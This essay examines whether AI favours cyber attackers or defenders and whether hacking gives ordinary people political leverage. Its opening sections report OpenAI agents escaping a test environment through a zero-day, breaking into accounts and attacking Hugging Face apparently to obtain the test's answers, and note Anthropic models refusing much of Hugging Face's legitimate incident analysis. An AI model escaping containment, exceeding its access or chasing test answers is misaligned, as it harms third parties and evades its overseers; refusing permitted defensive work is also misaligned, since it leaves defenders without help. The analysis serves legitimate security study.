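OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested both attack and defence outside a simulation. OpenAI had been running its models on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment with no access to the wider internet. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models got out by exploiting a zero-day in JFrog's Artifactory software. They broke into four accounts at four online services. They also attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the test's answers, from a badly secured system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

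According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents obtained several credentials and spread through several of the company's internal computer clusters over a weekend. In a later timeline, Hugging Face estimates that they spent about two and a half days inside. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which failed. The actions ran from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, an average of nearly three a minute.

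The agents could have done more damage than they did. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the test's challenges and solutions. They also read some operational records about searches. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, and confirmed that the software it distributes was clean.

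Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* that Hugging Face detected the intruders "almost instantly". The dates don't fit that description well. On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday at the earliest, the day the recorded activity ended. It also wrote that it had since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody responded that quickly during the weekend of the intrusion.

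AI helped Hugging Face find the intruders and understand what they had done. The company's monitoring system used a language model to separate suspicious signals from ordinary activity, and a combination of those signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to go through the log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

At first the responders used Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. The company said this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but the case does support one argument for open weights, since a victim without a model it could run itself might have had to do the analysis by hand.

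OpenAI took longer than its victim to understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company hadn't noticed its agent's days-long attack. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI identified the attack on Artifactory on 19 July and asked Hugging Face the next day to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were the intruders.

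The case shows that AI agents can discover a zero-day, use one organisation's weakness to reach another, and break into a technology company that has AI-assisted defences. Failure did them little harm, so they could keep going through thousands of failed actions. But Hugging Face discovered and removed the intruders within days, so an attacker who wanted to read its internal messages for a year would have failed.

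But the damage was limited largely because of what the agents were trying to do. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that they had made every potentially destructive request to its cloud systems only as a simulation. They also seem to have reached the test material they were looking for before anyone stopped them. If the balance depends on the attacker's aims, as Slayton argues, the attackers probably won. Someone who wanted to delete data could have done so that same weekend.

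The case is weaker evidence about ordinary people. The agents ran on a leading developer's computers, and at least one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI has since deactivated. The victim was also unusual, since few companies have the engineers and hardware to run a large open-weight model in an emergency.

### Delays that only help if someone is watching

Andrew Lohn's 2025 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collects arguments for why attackers or defenders have the advantage and considers how AI might change them. He concludes that there is no single answer, because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. Some changes could help either side. AI will probably make computer systems larger and harder to defend, but might reduce the number of network connections to monitor. It can replace an employee who would fall for a trick, but AI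 components have weaknesses of their own. The attack on Hugging Face began in the part of its platform that processes data for AI.

Lohn thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the tasks that now overwhelm security staff and if defenders keep up with newly discovered flaws and methods of attack. Defenders could then exploit their ability to slow an intruder down.

For example, a bank might delay every large transfer by an hour and send its staff an alert. If staff don't read the alerts until Monday, a thief who strikes on Saturday gets the money an hour later. If an AI system checks each alert within a minute and can block the transfer, an hour is plenty of time to stop the theft. AI makes the delay useful without lengthening it, and the attacker's own AI can't make the hour pass any faster.

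Hugging Face came closer to meeting Lohn's first condition than his second. Its AI picked out the right signals and analysed the log quickly, but the agents still had the weekend to operate. Many British victims of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 met neither condition, since the NCSC found that attackers were getting in through weaknesses such as default passwords. Lohn's answer is hard to prove wrong because it is conditional, but it does show what to measure. The time a company takes to act on an alert or install a patch may be more informative than the latest model's test scores.

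### Better at detecting than deceiving?

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, predicts that AI will favour defenders, because attackers depend on deception, defenders depend on detection, and AI is much better at detection. Language models are good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data, but he thinks they struggle to produce anything original enough to fool a capable opponent.

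He therefore distinguishes efficient attacks, which are fast and cheap, from effective ones, which reliably achieve their aim without being discovered. AI makes attackers more efficient, but he sees little evidence that it makes them more effective, whereas it helps defenders in both ways. He expects this "Automation Gap" to widen as the stakes rise, because large organisations have more data for their defensive AI to use and take more cunning to attack.

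Maschmeyer's evidence comes from three cases. In June 2025 an AI system called Xbow topped a public ranking of hackers after submitting nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, but a security researcher judged many of them fairly basic. Later that year a Chinese state-sponsored group chose about 30 targets and had Anthropic's Claude do 80–90% of the work. The group got into only a few, using mostly well-known tools, and Claude sometimes invented passwords. The third case is the breaches of the Mexican government. Maschmeyer points out that human hackers calling themselves Chronus had taken more than 15 times as much data from the same government a month earlier.

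These comparisons are weaker evidence than Maschmeyer thinks. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets a human team would have entered, so a low success rate doesn't show that AI made the group less effective. The amount of stolen data is also a poor measure, because one ministerial email could matter more than a terabyte of vehicle records.

Results from 2026 contradict part of Maschmeyer's theory. He expected language models to have trouble with the harder parts of an attack, such as building original tools, and described these limits as intrinsic to this kind of model. But AISI watched the Astra models build and repair their own tools on Zero Energy, and OpenAI's agents found a real zero-day in Artifactory, so at least some of the limits were temporary.

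His claim about deception has held up better, partly because few people have tested it. Zero Energy had no security team to deceive. In the later essay, he says OpenAI's agents were discovered because their "spray-gun approach" made them easy to notice. This explanation is reasonable, although the agents had no obvious reason to hide from Hugging Face. They may also have been capable of some deception, because Hugging Face had to separate the attack's real effects from decoy activity.

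An attacker could tell an agent to work more slowly, but would lose much of the benefit of using AI. At one action every ten minutes, 17,600 actions would take four months. A stealthier agent would presumably need fewer actions, but it would also have fewer chances to recover from mistakes. Maschmeyer suggests that defenders could build systems that mislead AI intruders and waste their tokens. If decoys made GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy ten times as long, its cost would rise from $168 to about $1,700. That would exceed the $1,000 that RAND allows for an amateur, though a professional could still pay.

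### Attack first, defence later

Experts consulted by the National Academies expect AI to help attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders in the long term, though the consultation includes no formal findings. They expect attackers to benefit first because AI can shorten much of an attacker's work, such as finding flaws and writing messages that trick people. It is harder to speed up the work of defenders, who have to check alerts, coordinate teams and install patches without breaking anything.

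Suppose an attack and the matching repair start together and each take ten days, and AI does some of the work ten times faster. If AI can speed up nine days of the attacker's work, the attack takes 1.9 days. If it can speed up only three days of the defender's work, because the other seven go on testing and approval, the repair takes 7.3 days. The attacker then finishes more than five days before the defender, even though both have the same model.

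The experts compare the present with the late 1990s and early 2000s, when organisations connected their computers to the internet faster than they learned to secure them. Major break-ins eventually led to safer software, new regulations and a cybersecurity profession. The experts think AI could likewise lead to much stronger defences, with systems that continuously test and repair themselves, if organisations invest in them.

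Maschmeyer's later essay predicts the same order of events for a different reason. He thinks many defenders will be slow to adopt AI because security has become a bureaucratic compliance exercise, and that this delay will give attackers a temporary opportunity. Once defenders catch up, he expects attacks on capable organisations to become harder than they are today. He also warns that attackers who expect AI to learn and block their methods might put everything into one enormous attack before it does.

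These accounts disagree about what would end the attackers' advantage. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better AI is enough because it eventually lets defenders find nearly all the flaws. The National Academies say better AI alone could make matters worse, because attackers would speed up while testing and approval took as long as before. Maschmeyer argues that adoption would end the advantage, provided organisations also patch their flaws faster. Nobody has given a good reason to expect any of these changes by a particular year.

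The first half of the prediction looks right so far. AI-assisted attacks on British organisations increased in the autumn, and they mostly harmed careless defenders. That fits the views of the National Academies and Maschmeyer better than it fits the model of flaw-finding, which doesn't cover leaked passwords.

The second half is still a forecast. The best evidence for it is that companies can now search their own code with better models than most attackers have, and that Hugging Face's AI found an intruder that was itself an AI. But nobody has shown that defenders are close to finding most of the flaws in any major program. If the best defensive tools stay expensive, as Withers fears, many organisations may never come close. Maschmeyer himself expects AI-assisted attacks to hurt small organisations most, rather than the powerful people some hoped these tools would threaten.

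## Whether the powerful can protect themselves better than everyone else

Premise 3 is about elites, so attacks that mostly hurt dental practices and small charities do little to support it. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, expect such attacks to multiply. They argue that most organisations have never defended themselves well, and that few suffered for it because few attackers had time to attack them.

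### Targets that nobody bothered to attack

Murphy and Stone call organisations that invest heavily in security "leading-edge". Google and other big technology companies invest because states often attack them and a breach could affect billions of users. Some distrust their own staff and machines by default, and search other companies' software for zero-days. Trailing-edge organisations run old software, have few security staff and patch slowly.

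There have long been far more badly defended organisations than damaging attacks on them. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of attackers' labour. A person had to choose the target, find a way in and move around the network, and many people with those skills could earn a comfortable living writing software instead. The risk of arrest deterred others. A firm with poor security could therefore go for years without serious trouble, which gave its managers a reason not to spend more on security.

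AI weakens all of these limits. An agent can do the work, people without training can direct it, and attacks reveal fewer of the human habits that investigators used to recognise attackers.

Suppose an attack on a three-person accountancy firm has a 20% chance of earning $1,000, so the expected return is $200. A hacker whose time costs $500 would leave the firm alone, but an AI agent that costs $20 makes the attack worthwhile. An attack on a bank might earn $1 million but succeed only once in 10,000 attempts. If each attempt takes $1,000 of computing power, the expected return is only $100, so the bank is still a bad target. As attacks get cheaper, the weakest targets become worth attacking first. Someone with a political grievance against the bank may not care about the return, but would still succeed only once in 10,000 attempts.

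Murphy and Stone also expect AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks that use it. A slow firm would then have to become faster than today's best defenders. The time between announcement and attack has begun to shrink. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help.

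The claim about scarce labour is harder to test, but the WannaCry attack of 2017 is relevant evidence. The malware spread by itself, so its makers needed no extra labour for each victim. It locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers, demanded a ransom and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Automation could evidently reach badly defended organisations long before AI agents existed. But victims paid only about $250,000 in total, perhaps a dollar per computer. An agent that examined each victim and worked out what was worth stealing might make such attacks far more profitable.

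### Who has the basic protections

Murphy and Stone cite the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025*, in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In the next edition, DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the figures were 34% and 47%. The two departments surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and found large differences by business size.

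| Share of businesses | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave staff security training in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Review the risks from their immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Pay an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

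Two-factor authentication follows the same pattern, with 43% of micro businesses and 90% of large ones using it. Yet large businesses also reported the most breaches and attacks. They have more employees to trick and more systems to protect. They are also probably better at noticing when something goes wrong, so a micro business that reported no breaches may have missed one.

The patching figure may make small firms look worse than they are, because it measures whether a firm has a patching policy. A shop whose laptops update automatically can truthfully answer that it has none.

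The survey shows little sign of the surge that Murphy and Stone predicted. The share of businesses reporting any breach or attack stayed at 43%, and the share reporting ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, fell from 3% to 1%. Half of the businesses that had been attacked said their most disruptive incident cost them nothing. But the interviews ended months before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in autumn 2026, so the next edition will be a better test of the prediction.

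### What money buys

An elite organisation can hire specialists to watch its network and decide which alerts matter. In micro businesses, the owner, chief executive or another senior manager usually handles security, and only 3% of the survey respondents from these businesses had an IT job.

Richer organizations can also replace old equipment sooner. Help Net Security reports that in November SonicWall urged customers to immediately replace its sixth-generation firewalls, which filter traffic entering a network. A bank can order new ones that afternoon, but a charity may have to wait for next year's budget, and its old firewall will be a known weak point until then.

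Organizations can put their most valuable systems on separate networks with no connection to staff email or the web. This is expensive because somebody has to run each network and carry information between them. It also doesn't always keep attackers out. Iran's enrichment plant had no internet connection when the Stuxnet worm reached it. On AISI's Zero Energy range, which simulates the network of an imaginary firm, both of OpenAI's Astra models got from the office systems to the research systems, although the firm administered the two sets of systems separately.

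The newest form of protection is early access to a model that finds software flaws. In October 2026, Anthropic opened its vetted programme to smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The first members had already spent six months searching their own software. Individuals still can't join the tier that permits simulated attacks.

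### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on the programme for Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Members then found flaws much faster than they fixed them. Between April and July they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software added about 5,500. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches released by October, or about seven for every hundred flaws, though the share repaired may be higher because one patch can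 fix several flaws. The data came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times as large, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Anthropic's work on open-source software matters more to outsiders, because companies and households everywhere depend on that software without paying for it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of its findings, and the figures for 2 November were as follows.

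| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087, of which 3,225 may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Companies using Anthropic's commercial scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they could fix their own code.

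Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by the beginning of September, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. At the pace of the following two months, they would need more than three years to patch the rest of the flaws already reported to them. But many of those reports will turn out to be mistaken or trivial. Claude rated the severity of 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers agreed on a rating that serious for only 51.3%.

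Garrity, the programme's most persistent critic, works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he notes that Anthropic's detailed ledger lists only 217 flaws as fixed, against a headline count of 629. The maintainers of Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had received 34 of the published reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to judge nine. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also found it odd that almost nothing had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic says it withholds them because attackers could use them before owners had installed the patches, but outsiders still can't check most of the claims.

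Garrity also points out that attackers have exploited only two of 442 published flaws that he credits Anthropic with finding, and he takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also exploit few of these flaws if the programme were working, since its purpose is to find flaws before attackers do. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that nobody had reported.

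Anthropic also warns that it counts a patch once the maintainer releases it, whether or not many people have installed it. Most copies of Firefox update themselves when Mozilla releases a patch, but a company that built a volunteer's small component into its product two years ago has to notice the patch, rebuild the product and persuade its customers to update. Elites gained most from Glasswing where they owned both the code and the machines that run it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

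### The price of breaking into a phone

The prices paid for exploits are another measure of how well a device protects its owner. Brokers buy unpublished exploits from their discoverers and resell them, mainly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5–7 million for its most valuable kind of iPhone exploit; in 2019 it had offered at most $3 million. Apple also pays people to report flaws instead of selling them, and in October 2025 it doubled its top reward to $2 million. A month earlier, it had begun selling iPhones with hardware that blocks many of the memory errors that spyware relies on.

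A $5 million iPhone exploit would cost five times what RAND assumes a crime syndicate can spend on an operation, and fits only the budgets of state-backed institutions. A government that uses the exploit on 100 phones pays only $50,000 per phone, although each use increases the risk that Apple will find and fix the flaw.

A rising price suggests that breaking in has become harder, but demand affects prices too. If governments doubled their spyware budgets, brokers could offer more for exploits that were no harder to find. The advertised figures are also maximum offers, which may differ from what anyone pays. They predate Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from them whether AI has since made these exploits cheaper. GLM-5.3 produced cheap exploits for Firefox, but it worked from patches that revealed the flaws, so its results don't show whether AI can cheaply find an unknown way into a fully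 updated phone.

Even if a phone is expensive to break into, an attacker may be able to read its messages for less, because the same messages are on the recipients' phones and perhaps on an assistant's laptop. In November Apple fixed a flaw that could have let a remote attacker join a group chat and read its messages, according to the 13 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

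Exploits lose most, but not all, of their value once a patch is available. The 20 November edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes criminals using two iPhone attack kits that target versions of Apple's software from 2018 to 2023. A billionaire and a student who both update their phones are safe from these kits, but a pensioner with an old phone may not be.

### Suppliers, staff and slow repairs

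The criminals reached those phones through Optimizely, a company whose software lets website owners test different versions of a page. The attacker exploited one flaw at Optimizely to put malicious code on the websites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and the bank HSBC. The code copied visitors' payment card numbers and replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own. HSBC could have secured every machine it owned and still missed this, because the code came from another company's systems.

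Only 48% of large British businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers. Even a review may not help much, since a supplier can develop a new flaw after passing it. Help Net Security reports that suspected Chinese spies exploited an unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, a program organisations use to manage large numbers of virtual computers, for more than two months before the maker released a patch. During that time, even customers who installed every patch promptly would have had no fix for the flaw.

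Rich people depend on shared services that they can't secure themselves. A billionaire can hire guards and a private doctor, but his calls cross a telephone network that he doesn't run, and a hospital that has lost its records can't treat him properly. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, disrupted fuel supplies well beyond the company, though the hackers reportedly said they hadn't intended such wide damage. But money makes it easier to get by when a shared service fails. The billionaire can fly to another city for treatment, which most of the hospital's patients can't afford to do.

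People inside a well-defended organisation can also let an attacker in. In the British survey, 38% of all businesses had received phishing messages, in which someone poses as a trusted person or company. Phishing was the most disruptive kind of attack for 69% of the businesses that had suffered any. AI can make such messages more convincing, but it can also help staff to check them. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. This is one success that the model's developer chose to publicise, so it is weak evidence of how often AI can stop such fraud, but it suggests that elites needn't rely on employees' judgement alone.

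Large organisations are often slow even when they know what to do. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, learned of a serious flaw in its web software in March 2017. It warned its staff and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through that application in May and went unnoticed for 76 days, copying the records of about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an audit had recommended that Equifax automate patching and make a full list of its equipment, but it had done neither. Murphy and Stone attribute this partly to security and IT operations being under different executives, whose teams communicated poorly.

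Equifax failed to install one patch in a year when far fewer were released. Microsoft released nearly 1,100 security fixes in November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, and Hackaday credits AI for much of the increase. A company that tests each fix before installing it now has about ten times as many to test. It can start with the flaws that attackers are known to use, since only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 catalogued in 2026 were on the American government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. But choosing well takes staff who understand the company's systems, so a large budget helps here too.

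### Protection that somebody else pays for

Ordinary people get some of the best security in the world without paying for it separately. Apple, Google and Microsoft spend heavily to protect their products, and automatic updates deliver the improvements to every customer. A pensioner whose phone updates itself overnight may get a patch sooner than a bank that tests each update for a week before installing it.

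An incident in October 2026 showed how quickly browser makers can protect their users. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and an Indian company that issues them, eMudhra, had created eight signing keys so badly that anyone could have worked them out and used them to make a convincing copy of a bank's website. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (23 October 2026) reports that Google's Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours of being told about the problem, and Mozilla within three. Most users had to do nothing. Hackaday expected other kinds of software to take much longer.

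Automatic updates protect people only as long as the maker chooses to provide them. Microsoft extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, which helps people who can't afford a new computer, but it didn't have to. The router in the dentist's waiting room never had automatic updates. Ordinary people who rely on these updates also depend on the same few companies that supporters of counterpower want to check, and they can't easily refuse an update they dislike and still get the security fixes.

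### A billionaire, a ministry and a three-person company

A billionaire's phone is very hard to attack directly if he keeps it up to date, but his wealth has little to do with this, since his driver can buy the same phone and get the same updates. His money adds advisers who can inspect the phone and tell him to turn on its strictest settings. But his wealth and position also attract attackers who can spend millions, which his driver doesn't have to worry about. An amateur would do better to target the people around him, such as a relative who reuses passwords or an accountant with an old laptop. This would give ordinary people power over him only if the relative or accountant had something he wants to keep secret.

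A national ministry may have a bigger budget than a billionaire but weaker defences. It can call on the country's intelligence agencies, and the government can order it to fix flaws quickly, as the American government did in November when it gave agencies three days to patch a remote-login program. But a ministry that pays pensions through a system from the 1990s can't turn it off for a month to replace it. Murphy and Stone mention the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records. Investigators blamed weak management and internal politics as well as technology. AI could help a ministry understand and rewrite old programs, but the ministry would still have to test the new ones before using them to pay pensions. A small group reportedly broke into at least nine Mexican public bodies with AI's help, which suggests that some governments are exposed to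 people with modest resources. However, much of the information such attackers find is about ordinary citizens.

A three-person company has no security department, and only 44% of micro businesses pay an outsider to handle security. But it may have less to defend than any single office in the ministry. If its staff use up-to-date laptops, keep their files with a large cloud provider and require a second proof of identity to log in, they get much of the protection that a leading technology company has built for itself. They could also replace all their equipment in a day. The company becomes an easy target if it runs its own server and doesn't maintain it. Attackers have exploited two of the flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, one in Ghost, a program for running blogs and newsletters, and the other in a simple file-sharing server.

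The ministry is more powerful than the small company and may be easier to break into, so premise 3 is already true of some elites. It is much less convincing for the big cloud companies and AI developers, which own their code, have the newest models and can update millions of machines at once. These companies make mistakes too. Chinese government hackers broke into Microsoft in 2023, and an official review called the company's security culture "inadequate". But an amateur with an agent has a better chance of breaking into a town council than into any of these companies, and a town council is probably not the kind of powerful institution she wanted to check.

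## When the ability to do harm gives political leverage

Suppose the web designer gets into a ministry's network after all and wants the ministry to stop cutting disability benefits. She can wipe its files or publish them. According to premise 4, people in her position can use such damage to change policy. For an attack to change policy, someone at the ministry must also decide that giving in is better than holding out.

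### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be despotic, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. He thought the American and French revolutions were possible because workshops almost anywhere could make muskets. Rifles were more complicated but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Moroccans and Tibetans could fight for independence. Only three or four countries could manage the industrial effort needed to build an atomic bomb. Orwell expected two or three super-states to divide the world and rule over people who could no longer revolt.

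By this rule, an AI agent that can break into a simulated company for $168 looks more like a musket than a bomb. But Orwell thought a simple weapon helped the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A software company can answer an exploit by fixing the flaw, though the fix protects only the customers who install it.

Orwell's rule also leaves out the people who operate the expensive weapons, and a tank gives a government power over a crowd only if its crew will fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out that he didn't foresee what would happen when a super-state collapsed. In 1989 crowds in eastern Europe brought down governments that had tanks, mostly without bloodshed and without any new weapon. Moscow had decided not to send troops, and few local officials wanted to order a massacre.

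The American historian Carroll Quigley made the rule more exact in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983). He calls a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man can buy it with at most a year's savings and learn to use it within weeks or months, and "specialist" if it is expensive and requires long training. Quigley thinks amateur weapons encourage majority rule and specialist weapons encourage authoritarian government. He dates the golden age of amateur weapons to around 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100. Around 1100, fewer than one European in a hundred could afford a knight's equipment or a castle.

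An AI hacking agent easily passes both of his tests. But he also says the Winchester made people equal because no government could get anything better, whereas governments can get better AI than the public can, and get it sooner.

Quigley's history also counts against the online commenter's claim that firearms made the masses politically relevant. According to Quigley, guns remained expensive and hard to use for more than four hundred years after they reached Europe, and equality came only with cheap handguns in the nineteenth century. An article from the Independent Institute (1983) opens with a 1961 passage in which he hoped for new weapons so cheap and simple that guerrillas could make the superpowers' arsenals useless and revive democracy.

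The twentieth century fits Quigley's theory badly. Most countries gave women the vote after 1880, while machine guns, tanks and aircraft were moving power back to specialists, and western Europe has been democratic for decades under the protection of nuclear weapons. Quigley allows that politics may lag behind weapons by a generation or even a century, but with a lag that long, hardly any date could count against the theory. He also admits that it deals more with weapons than with the organisation and morale of the people using them.

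His distinction between weapons that destroy and weapons that compel is more useful here than the grand theory. A guard with a rifle can kill a prisoner but can't make him climb into a van if he flatly refuses, whereas a guard with a baton can apply as much force as it takes to get him in. Like the guard with the rifle, the designer who can wipe the ministry's files can do damage but can't make the ministry comply if it flatly refuses.

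### Paying people off or giving them the vote

Even if the poor can revolt, the rich might pay them not to. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites sometimes shared power instead because a promise of money lasts only as long as the threat of revolt.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. A revolt would be hopeless in some years, but in any given year there is a probability *q* that the poor are able to revolt. If they do, they always succeed and then share the economy, though the fighting destroys part of it. To prevent this, the elite can tax itself and hand out the money, or it can extend the vote, which it can't later take back.

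Suppose a poor worker earns 10 a year. A revolution would give him 12 a year for good, and the highest practical taxes on the rich would give him 13. He won't revolt if he expects the payments to continue, but the elite has no reason to pay in safe years. If he values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, the elite's offer in a dangerous year is worth the same to him as a steady income of:

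13 − 2.7(1 − *q*)

If one year in five is dangerous, this is 10.84, so he would rather revolt and the elite has to give him the vote. If four years in five are dangerous, it is 12.46, and the payments are enough to prevent a revolt. With these numbers, the elite can avoid sharing power when *q* is above about 63%.

So elites extend the vote when the population can revolt only occasionally, but give it money instead when it can revolt nearly all the time. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the period, built a welfare state. If AI gave ordinary people a permanent threat, as believers in counterpower hope, elites might still keep control by paying them off every year.

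Acemoglu and Robinson also assume away two of the hardest problems. In their model, revolts always succeed, and nobody stays home because he expects everyone else to. Revolution is also attractive in the model because the poor take over the economy, whereas someone who wipes a ministry's files hurts the government without being able to replace it, and gains nothing to live on.

The theory has some historical support. Aidt and Jensen (2011) tested it on Europe between 1820 and 1938 in *Workers of the World, Unite!* and found that the threat of revolution helped to spread the vote. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when revolutions in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands.

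In *Inequality and Democratisation*, Ansell and Samuels think Acemoglu and Robinson are wrong about whose fear led to democracy. They think newly rich groups, such as factory owners, demanded a share of power to stop the old landed elite from seizing their wealth. They compare Britain, which was very unequal when it extended the vote in 1867, with China in 1880, where nearly everyone was equally poor and no such reform followed. Unlike China, Britain had a prosperous middle class with wealth to protect and the means to fight for it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the middle class and rivalries within the elite played a part, but think fear of revolution mattered most in giving the vote to the poor.

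If Ansell and Samuels are right, a group gains political power by becoming economically important. A hacking tool doesn't make anyone more economically important, and AI may make people less so.

### When the state no longer needs workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains why some people think ordinary citizens will soon lose their leverage. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even states without elections have had reasons to educate citizens and listen to them. If AI does most of the work, a government can raise its money by taxing the owners of AI and run its offices with few officials.

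Ordinary people would lose the most leverage if AI replaced soldiers and police. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks a coup. Automated forces would remove that risk. A government with autonomous weapons might not need people willing to fire on a crowd, as the governments of eastern Europe did in 1989. AI might also let the state predict protests and stop them before they grow.

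Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare this future with oil states, whose governments have little financial reason to invest in their people because their income comes from oil. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in doing so. It also claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for the two Gulf states. Saudi citizens are fairly well off but have almost no say in government, which is closer to what Acemoglu and Robinson's payments would produce.

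Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Existing institutions can evidently survive a change in where a government's money comes from, though Norway also still needed its workers.

These arguments make premise 4 urgent for some people, because if strikes and tax revolts stop working, a new way of hurting the powerful may look like the only replacement. But the need for a replacement isn't evidence that hacking will provide one.

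### What a threat needs

A strike works well as a threat because it meets five conditions. It affects something the target values. It stops if the target gives in. It still works when announced in advance, since even with warning an employer can't run a port without dockers. The workers can repeat it. And enough people back it that the employer can't ignore them or replace them all. Hacking meets some of these conditions much less well.

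| Condition | A dock strike | A threat to use a software flaw | A threat to publish stolen files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches something the target values | Trade stops | Depends on what the system does | Depends on what the files reveal |
| Stops if the target gives in | Dockers go back to work | The target has to trust a stranger | Copies may remain anywhere |
| Survives being announced | Yes | The owner can look for the flaw and repair it | Yes, once the files are copied |
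| Can be repeated | For as long as the workers hold out | Takes another flaw | Takes new secrets |
| Has many people behind it | Can't happen otherwise | One person is enough | One person is enough |

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an attack would do harm *H*. The target thinks the attack will happen with probability *p* if it refuses the demand and with probability *r* if it complies. Complying costs *C*. The target should give in only if:

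(*p* − *r*)*H* > *C*

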